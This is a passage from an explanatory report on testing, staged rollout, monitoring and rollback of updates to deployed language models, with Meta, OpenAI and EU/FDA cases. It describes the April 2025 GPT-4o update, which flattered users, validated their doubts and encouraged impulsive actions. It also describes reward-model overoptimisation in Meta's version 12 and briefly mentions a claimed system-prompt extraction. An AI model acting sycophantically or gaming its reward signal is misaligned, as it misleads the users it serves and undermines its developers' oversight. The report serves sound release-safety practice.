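Nie and colleagues' tests at Meta included standard benchmarks, human comparisons and measures such as reply length, emoji use, preachiness and unnecessary refusals. In the human comparisons, annotators chatted with both versions at once and chose the better reply at each turn. The software then picked one of the two replies at random to continue the conversation, so that the history would not favor either version. GitHub tests candidates on targeted cases, then has its own and Microsoft's engineers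 use them in their daily work, and then tries the most promising ones on real requests. It rejected nearly thirty candidates over the summer of 2025 before finding one good enough to replace the model it had released in May.

### Meta's version 12

The reward model gave Meta's failed version 12 a win rate of 70.7 percent on user traffic but only 43.7 percent on internal traffic. Successful versions had scored between 50 and 65 percent on user traffic. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9 percent and engagement breadth was flat, at +0.05 percent.

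Nie and colleagues describe the two win rates in one place as results on different conversations and in another as results from reward models trained on different traffic. Either way, the two rates should have roughly agreed, but they were 27 points apart. The team's explanation is that training had pushed the chatbot toward replies unlike those the reward model had learned from, where its scores were unreliable. On the preference scale from the first section, a 70.7 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.88 points and a 60 percent win rate to 0.41. By the reward model's measure, version 12 had moved about twice as far in one update as the team now considers ideal.

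The 65 percent ceiling that the team adopted afterwards is a reasonable precaution, but there is little evidence for that exact number. A ceiling of 68 or 70 percent would have separated version 12 from the successful versions just as well. Only one of the eight versions released after launch failed, and even if failure were unrelated to win rate, there would be a one in eight chance that the failed version was the one with the highest win rate.

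The team made another change besides the ceiling. It revised its annotator instructions and training data mix to reduce emoji use, which had risen sharply in versions 11 and 12. Either change could have helped versions 13 to 15, which increased engagement again. Emoji use alone would have been a poor reason to block a release, since version 11 still increased engagement depth by 18.2 percent.

The gap between the two measures is probably more useful to another company than the specific ceiling. The right ceiling depends on the reward model and on how often two replies are close in quality, and a fixed ceiling would also reject an update that is much better. A large gap is suspicious whatever the scale. The support company could require an update to do at least as well as the old version on a measure not used in training, and have staff read a sample of answers whenever the reward model's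 win rate is unusually high.

### When the test labels are wrong

The people who mark the test make mistakes too. In the experiment with three annotators described earlier, Nie and colleagues tested their reward models in two ways. One test used a single randomly chosen annotator's label for each pair of replies, and the other kept only the unanimous pairs. These are the results for reward models that score one reply at a time:

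| Training labels | Accuracy on single-annotator labels | Accuracy on unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels, including conflicting ones | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training improved accuracy by almost nothing on the first test, which used single labels, but by about 4 points on the second, which used unanimous ones. Reward models that read both replies together improved by 1.5 to 2.4 points on the single labels and by 5.0 to 5.8 on the unanimous ones, so the noisy test did show some of their progress.

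Random marking errors make a real difference between versions look smaller, as they do in training, and they also make negative flips appear where there were none. Suppose two versions word their answers slightly differently but get the same 900 of 1,000 questions right, and a marker misjudges 5 percent of answers at random. The results will show about 48 negative flips, more than the 40 in the support company's test. Staff should therefore check the marking of each flip before they look for a cause. They should also recheck some of the fixes, because otherwise the corrections will all favor the new version.

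The company could use unanimous labels to measure whether the assistant has improved. These labels leave out faults that only one annotator noticed, so the company could read the disputed cases separately.

### Small losses that add up

If the company allows each release to be up to 0.5 points worse than the one before, the assistant could be 20 points worse after 40 releases, even though every release passed. With a new release every five hours, as Cursor can manage with Composer, this could happen in just over eight days. Each loss would be hard to detect because 0.5 points is smaller than the chance error of a 1,000-case test, but comparing the latest version with the first would clearly show the total drop.

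Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, a series of approvals can lead to a much worse drug. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates bio-creep in medical software that sorts patients into two groups. It measures sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients the software clears. An update could lower either one by up to 5 percentage points as long as it raised the other.

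In the first simulation, the developer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. When approval depended only on a comparison with the last approved version, both measures fell from about 79 to 72 percent. Comparing every proposal with the original version instead kept both at about 78 percent.

A fixed baseline has a different problem once the software has improved: a later version can lose much of the gain and still beat the original. In the second simulation, the proposals first got better and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Software that started at about 70 percent could rise to 80 and then fall back. It ended at 75 percent under the fixed baseline, compared with 80 percent when each proposal had to be acceptable relative to the last approved version.

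The policies that did well in both simulations compared each proposal with every version approved so far, but they were slower to accept good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, their average performance over the whole run was 1.3 to 1.8 points lower than when proposals were compared only with the last version.

The support company could approximate this by comparing each new version with the one in service, the original, and the best so far. It should test all the versions on the same fresh cases, because the best version's old score was probably partly due to luck. It can then limit the total decline, for example by requiring every release to score no more than 1 point below the best version. *ContinualDrive* (2026) uses a fixed baseline for self-driving software. It compares every update with the version originally in service and counts the driving situations that the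 original passed and the update fails.

### Many checks and many releases

A company that follows all this advice will soon have 20 checks. If 20 independent checks each have a 5 percent chance of flagging a harmless update, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The real figure would be lower because checks that share questions tend to raise alarms together, but the company would still hold back many good updates or learn to ignore the alarms.

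The standard correction divides the 5 percent among the 20 checks, so that each raises a false alarm 0.25 percent of the time and the chance of at least one false alarm is 4.9 percent. This makes real damage harder to detect. A check that would have caught a particular loss 80 percent of the time catches it only 37 percent of the time. Retesting is usually better. The company can leave each check at 5 percent and repeat any that raises an alarm, using new cases. A check then raises two false alarms in a row 0.25 percent of the time. Both tests catch the same real loss 64 percent of the time, or 76 percent if the second is large enough to catch it 95 percent of the time by itself.

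The company doesn't need to correct for the number of checks under the non-inferiority rule. Zhang and colleagues explain that a harmful update must pass the check that measures its harm, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent, however many other checks there are. They simulated an update with 32 topics, one of which had lost slightly more than the limit. The non-inferiority rule allowed the release in 2.6 percent of trials. A rule that blocked updates only for statistically significant harm, corrected for 32 checks, allowed it in 99.7 percent.

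Requiring an update to pass every check also blocks some good updates. If a good update has a 95 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent checks, it passes all of them only 36 percent of the time. The company should therefore reserve strict limits for a few guardrail metrics, such as how often the model reveals private data or cancels the wrong order, and make those tests large. A poor result on any other metric can lead to a closer review instead of blocking the release.

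A company that tests several candidates and releases any that passes needs to correct for the number of candidates. With 100 harmful candidates, Zhang and colleagues' uncorrected procedure released a harmful one in 97.5 percent of trials. Dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0 percent.

A drop on one topic can also be hidden in the overall score. Kübler and colleagues therefore combine a test on all cases pooled with a test for the largest drop on any single benchmark. One compressed model had lost only 0.1 points overall, a change that chance could easily explain, but the per-benchmark test flagged it.

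The same arithmetic applies to successive releases. If 40 harmful updates each have a 5 percent chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one gets through is 87 percent. Sun and colleagues fix the total risk in advance and allow each update a smaller share of it than the last. In the simplest version, update number r gets a share of 6 / (π² × r²), and the shares never add up to more than 1, however many updates follow. With a total risk of 5 percent, the first update is allowed 3.0 percent, the second 0.76 percent and the fortieth 0.002 percent. The number of test cases needed grows much more slowly than the shares shrink, so the fortieth update needs only about three times as many as the first.

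Sun and colleagues tested the shrinking risk budget on two automated data analysts that a language model kept revising. The analysts were supposed to report a false discovery at most 5 percent of the time. Without any checks, the rates reached 9.8 and 18.3 percent, but with the budget both stayed below 5 percent. The researchers could simulate new test data for every update. The support company would need thousands of newly marked conversations each time, which is impractical if it releases several versions a day. It could instead run a short test of the guardrail metrics on every release and a large weekly test that compares the current version with the fixed baseline and the best version so far.

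## Releasing in stages, monitoring and rolling back

Stored test questions can't show how customers will react to a new version over days or months. The company therefore releases an update gradually, so that it can withdraw a bad one before it reaches everybody. (The support assistant's numbers are invented again, and each of its 100,000 daily questions counts as one conversation.)

### From silent running to full release

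In silent running, also called shadow deployment, the new version receives a copy of every customer's message and writes an answer that only staff can see. The old version still serves the customer. Staff can compare the two versions' speed, answer length, refusals and proposed actions on real requests. If the new version issues a command to cancel an order, the software must record the command without carrying it out. Silent running can't show how a longer conversation with the new version would go, because the customer replies only to the old version. If the new version asks which order the customer meant, for example, the customer never sees the question.

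Next, the company gives the new version to 1 percent of customers, who account for 1,000 conversations a day. This stage is meant to catch major faults before they reach many customers. A fault in one conversation out of 100 will almost certainly appear on the first day, and will affect about 10 customers instead of the 1,000 it would affect in a full release. A fault in one conversation out of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of appearing that day.

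If nothing goes wrong, the company runs a larger A/B test. It has to assign customers at random, because volunteers or customers from a single country may react differently from the rest. It should also keep each customer on the same version across conversations. Otherwise, a customer might have a problem with the new version but complain during a later conversation with the old one, and the complaint would count against the wrong version. Conversations with the same customer tend to have similar outcomes, so they provide less information than the same number of conversations with different customers. If customers average three conversations each and the correlation between a customer's outcomes is 0.2, the test needs about 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.4 times as many conversations as it would if each came from a different customer.

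After the full release, the company can leave a random 1 percent of customers on an old version for several months. This holdback group reveals drift too slow for any single A/B test to detect. Suppose that 15 percent of customers return with the same problem, and that each of 40 updates raises this figure by 0.05 percentage points. Detecting one such increase would take about 8 million customers in each group, while detecting the total increase of 2 points would take about 5,300.

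A holdback group also reveals changes in the customers themselves, which rerunning old test questions does not. The company could move half of the group to the current version and compare these customers' ratings with those of customers who have used it all along. Because customers were assigned to the groups at random, a lasting difference would suggest that people have adapted to the assistant. However, customers in the holdback group miss real improvements, and staff have to keep the old version's facts up to date.

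### Guardrails and rare harms

Suppose the update raises approval by 2 points but doubles wrongly canceled orders from 1 to 2 per 1,000 conversations. If wrong cancellations are a guardrail metric, the company stops the release regardless of the approval rate. User votes are a poor guardrail for a model trained on them. The company should choose its guardrails and their limits before the test starts, because it is easy to explain away a bad result after seeing good ones.

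A guardrail offers little protection if the test is too small. For an ordinary comparison of two rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of conversations needed in each group is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (its power). With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the answer is about 23,500. Smaller tests will usually miss the change:

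| Conversations per group | Expected wrong cancellations, old and new | Chance of detecting the doubling | Time with 1% of traffic in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 and 2 | About 5% | 1 day |
| 5,000 | 5 and 10 | 25% | 5 days |
| 10,000 | 10 and 20 | 45% | 10 days |
| 23,500 | 23.5 and 47 | 80% | 3–4 weeks |
| 50,000 | 50 and 100 | 98% | 7 weeks |

A five-day test that finds no significant increase is therefore weak evidence that the update is safe. After full release, the doubling would mean 100 extra wrong cancellations a day.

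The company can shorten the test by comparing the 1 percent with all the other customers instead of an equally small group. The new version then needs only about 12,000 conversations. Checking only conversations that involve a cancellation saves staff a lot of reading, though it doesn't shorten the test much. If these make up 5 percent of the total, staff have to check about 1,140 conversations per group instead of 23,500. If they notice only half of the wrong cancellations, the test needs twice as many conversations, about 47,000 per group.

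### Checking the results every day

Companies usually want to check a guardrail before four weeks have passed, but repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. The 5 percent false-alarm rate of an ordinary test applies to a single look, planned in advance. If the two versions are equally good and the company checks after each tenth of the data, it has a 19 percent chance of seeing a "significant" difference at some point. With 20 checks, the chance is 25 percent, and if the company kept checking forever, it would be certain to get a false alarm eventually. This happens because chance differences come and go as data accumulate, and each check is another opportunity to mistake one for a real difference.

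Likewise, if the company stops the test the first time approval looks significantly better, it will release many updates that improve nothing.

Sequential tests allow repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. In a simple design with ten checks, a result counts only if its p-value is below about 1.06 percent instead of 5 percent, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent. The test takes longer when the groups differ little or not at all, using up to about 30,600 conversations per group instead of 23,500.

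Other sequential tests allow a check after every conversation. Suppose long records show that the old version wrongly cancels 1 order per 1,000 conversations, and the company wants to know whether the new one has doubled that rate. It starts with a score of 1. Each wrong cancellation doubles the score, because it is twice as likely if the rate has doubled. Every other conversation multiplies the score by 0.998/0.999, which lowers it slightly. If the rate has not changed, the average multiplier is:

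0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × (0.998/0.999) = 1

The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, because otherwise the average winnings would exceed the stake. The company can therefore stop the release when the score reaches 20 and keep its false-alarm rate at or below 5 percent, no matter how often it checks the score.

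If the rate has doubled, the score reaches 20 after roughly 8,500 conversations on average. If the rate is ten times as high, it takes fewer than 600, so the worst faults stop the release soonest. These figures are lower than 23,500 partly because the test treats the old rate as known and checks only for increases. If cancellations go wrong more often that week for another reason, such as a fault in the order system, the test will count those errors against the new version. Comparing with a simultaneous control group avoids this but needs more data.

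### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The company explained what happened first briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them. Training included reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The April update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

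The new version then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Its scores on stored tests, including those for behavior, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new version before launch, thought it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while and had research under way on related problems, but its release process did not test for it. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had reacted well.

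OpenAI gives this timeline:

- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began the rollout.
- **Friday, April 25:** The rollout was complete.
- **Sunday, April 27:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm quickly.
- **Monday, April 28:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

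OpenAI restored the old version of the ChatGPT model for free users first and planned to restore it for paying users later on Tuesday, according to a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

Besides complimenting users excessively, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model whose goals differed so clearly from those the company wanted. OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited sycophancy.

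A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented the launch. OpenAI's tests measured votes, preferences between two answers and patterns of use. If flattery earns approval, testing on more users only makes the company more confident in the wrong conclusion, because a larger sample doesn't remove vote errors that depend on the answer. A guardrail for sycophancy could have stopped the release, as could a rule that let testers' doubts delay it. A slower rollout would at least have exposed fewer people to the faulty version.

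### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI is in a position to know what it trained, which tests it ran, and what its staff decided and when. It is less certain why the model became sycophantic, and in its May account it called its explanation an "early assessment". Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought each "may have played a part" in combination. It believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the votes had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

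Changes that pass separate tests can still fail when combined. Suppose the original reward for a flattering answer is 0.30 lower than for a plain one, and each of three changes shrinks that gap by 0.12. After any one change, the reward for flattery is still 0.18 lower, so training discourages it, but after all three it is 0.06 higher, so training encourages it.

To establish the cause, OpenAI would have to train versions of the update that each leave out one change, then measure sycophancy in each. Neither account reports such an experiment or the weight given to the votes. OpenAI's evidence therefore doesn't establish the popular claim that thumbs-up votes made ChatGPT sycophantic. That claim is closer to the first account, in which OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and didn't mention the other changes.

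The system prompt may also have contributed to the flattery. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and to have found differences that could explain it. But OpenAI had changed the prompt as part of the repair, so the differences don't prove that the earlier prompt was a cause.

OpenAI promised several changes:

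- It would treat behavior problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its other tests.
- It would give more weight to staff who try out the model by hand.
- It would sometimes let volunteers test a version before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.
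- It would revise its use of feedback to favor users' long-term satisfaction.

The first two address the April failure most directly. Volunteers may help less, because people who sign up to try new versions could like flattery as much as the A/B users apparently did. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a vote, but measuring it takes months and requires something like a holdback group.

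There is some evidence that OpenAI followed through on testing. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 included a sycophancy evaluation and reported that, in early measurements of live responses, sycophancy was less than a third as common as with GPT-4o. This suggests that GPT-5 was better by OpenAI's own measure, but it doesn't show which of the changes was responsible, or whether OpenAI would now hold back a version that users liked and testers didn't. The public record is a poor guide to whether it would do so, because outsiders rarely learn of launches that a company blocks internally.

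### Restoring more than the weights

The support company should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback and who can order one. Suppose a fault affects 1 in 100 answers after a full release. If the company notices after two days and moves customers back steadily over the third day, about 2,500 customers will get a faulty answer. If it had released the update to only 1 percent of customers, about 25 would. Keeping the old version running during the release makes switching back faster. OpenAI's rollback took a day partly because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

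A checkpoint contains only the model's weights, and the assistant's behavior depends on much else. The company should save the following together for each release:

- **Weights**, including any adapters.
- **Prompts.** Suppose staff told an over-apologetic new version never to apologize. If that instruction stays in place, the old version may become curt, and nobody has tested the combination.
- **Memories and the search system.** The faulty version may have stored bad rules or written false notes about customers. Restoring last week's copy would remove them, but it would also delete a customer's new address. Each entry therefore needs a date and the version that wrote it, so that staff can remove some and keep others.
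- **Reward settings**, including the reward model, the weights on each signal and the filters. If these stay as they were, the next training run will probably produce the same fault.
- **Tools and surrounding software.** An old model may not know how to use a new version of the order system.

Rolling back a model doesn't reverse actions it has already taken, such as wrongly canceling an order, so the company also needs a list of the faulty version's actions and the customers affected.

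The company should also quarantine votes on the faulty version. In the example above, it would have collected about 10,000 of them by the end of the third day. If the fault was flattery, many will be approving, and training on them would bring the flattery back. The company should not delete the votes, because staff need them to find out what went wrong, and the complaints among them may make useful tests. It also has to quarantine anything already built from them, such as a retrained reward model, a batch of replay examples or a reference model averaged with the faulty weights.

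The first votes after a rollback may also be misleading, because some customers will have got used to constant praise. Until ratings settle, the company can judge the restored version by order records. It can also compare ratings from customers who used the faulty version with ratings from customers who never used it.

Rolling back is not always the best response. If the new version fixed a leak of private data, restoring the old one to remove a new fault would bring the leak back. The company might then do better to switch off the faulty function, or pass requests for it to staff, while it repairs the new version. Changing the prompt can be a quick first step, as it was for OpenAI, but it leaves the faulty weights in place, and the new prompt has usually had little testing.

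### Requirements in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable countermeasures. The article also requires resilience against errors and lists backup and fail-safe plans, which could include a rollback plan, as one way to achieve it. Where appropriate, developers must also prevent, detect and respond to attempts to poison the training data, such as organized false votes.

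High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An assistant that tracks parcels and cancels orders would probably not qualify. The rule sets no numerical limit on bias and prescribes no test. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identified legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's provisions.

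These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company that updates its model every week would have to judge when the accumulated changes become significant.

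A learning system could also need repeated approval, because a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4), as quoted in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, exempts changes that the developer determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes learning systems as "automatically adapting" how they work. That description fits a model that updates itself better than one that engineers retrain and release by hand, so it is less clear how the feedback-loop rule and the exemption apply to manually retrained models.

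The amending regulation also lets developers, under strict conditions, use sensitive personal data such as ethnicity to detect and correct serious bias. It specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. A company could use such data to check whether learning from the majority's votes has made its model worse for a minority. It may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough, and it must delete the sensitive data afterward.

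### Requirements for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. A developer normally needs a new authorization for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the developer submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the developer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

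The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA issued it on August 18, 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance explains in detail what a plan should contain:

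- It can cover both manual updates and "continuous learning", in which software makes the changes automatically.
- The developer should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. This guards against small losses that add up over many updates.
- If a change fails its tests and the developer can't resolve the failure, the developer records it and does not release the change.
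- The plan should explain how the developer will keep test data separate from training data, prevent malicious additions, inform users of updates and monitor the device afterward.

The guidance is not binding, but an authorized plan has legal force. A developer who departs from the plan may be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, and the FDA can respond by seeking seizure or an injunction.

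The planned changes must be specific and testable. A plan to retrain a skin cancer detection program on new, confirmed diagnoses could qualify if it set a minimum accuracy for each group of patients. A plan to adapt a medical chatbot to whatever its users reward would be hard to authorize, because nobody can say in advance how the chatbot would change.

The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate devices based on generative AI. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on August 18 and asked for comments. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) reports that the agency is considering shadow deployment before approval and, afterward, repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs and monitoring for declining performance. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring later. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested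 this before but has been reluctant to do it in practice.

Comments closed on October 19, 2026. The FDA's priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 include draft guidance on generative AI and a final version of its January 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their use, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).
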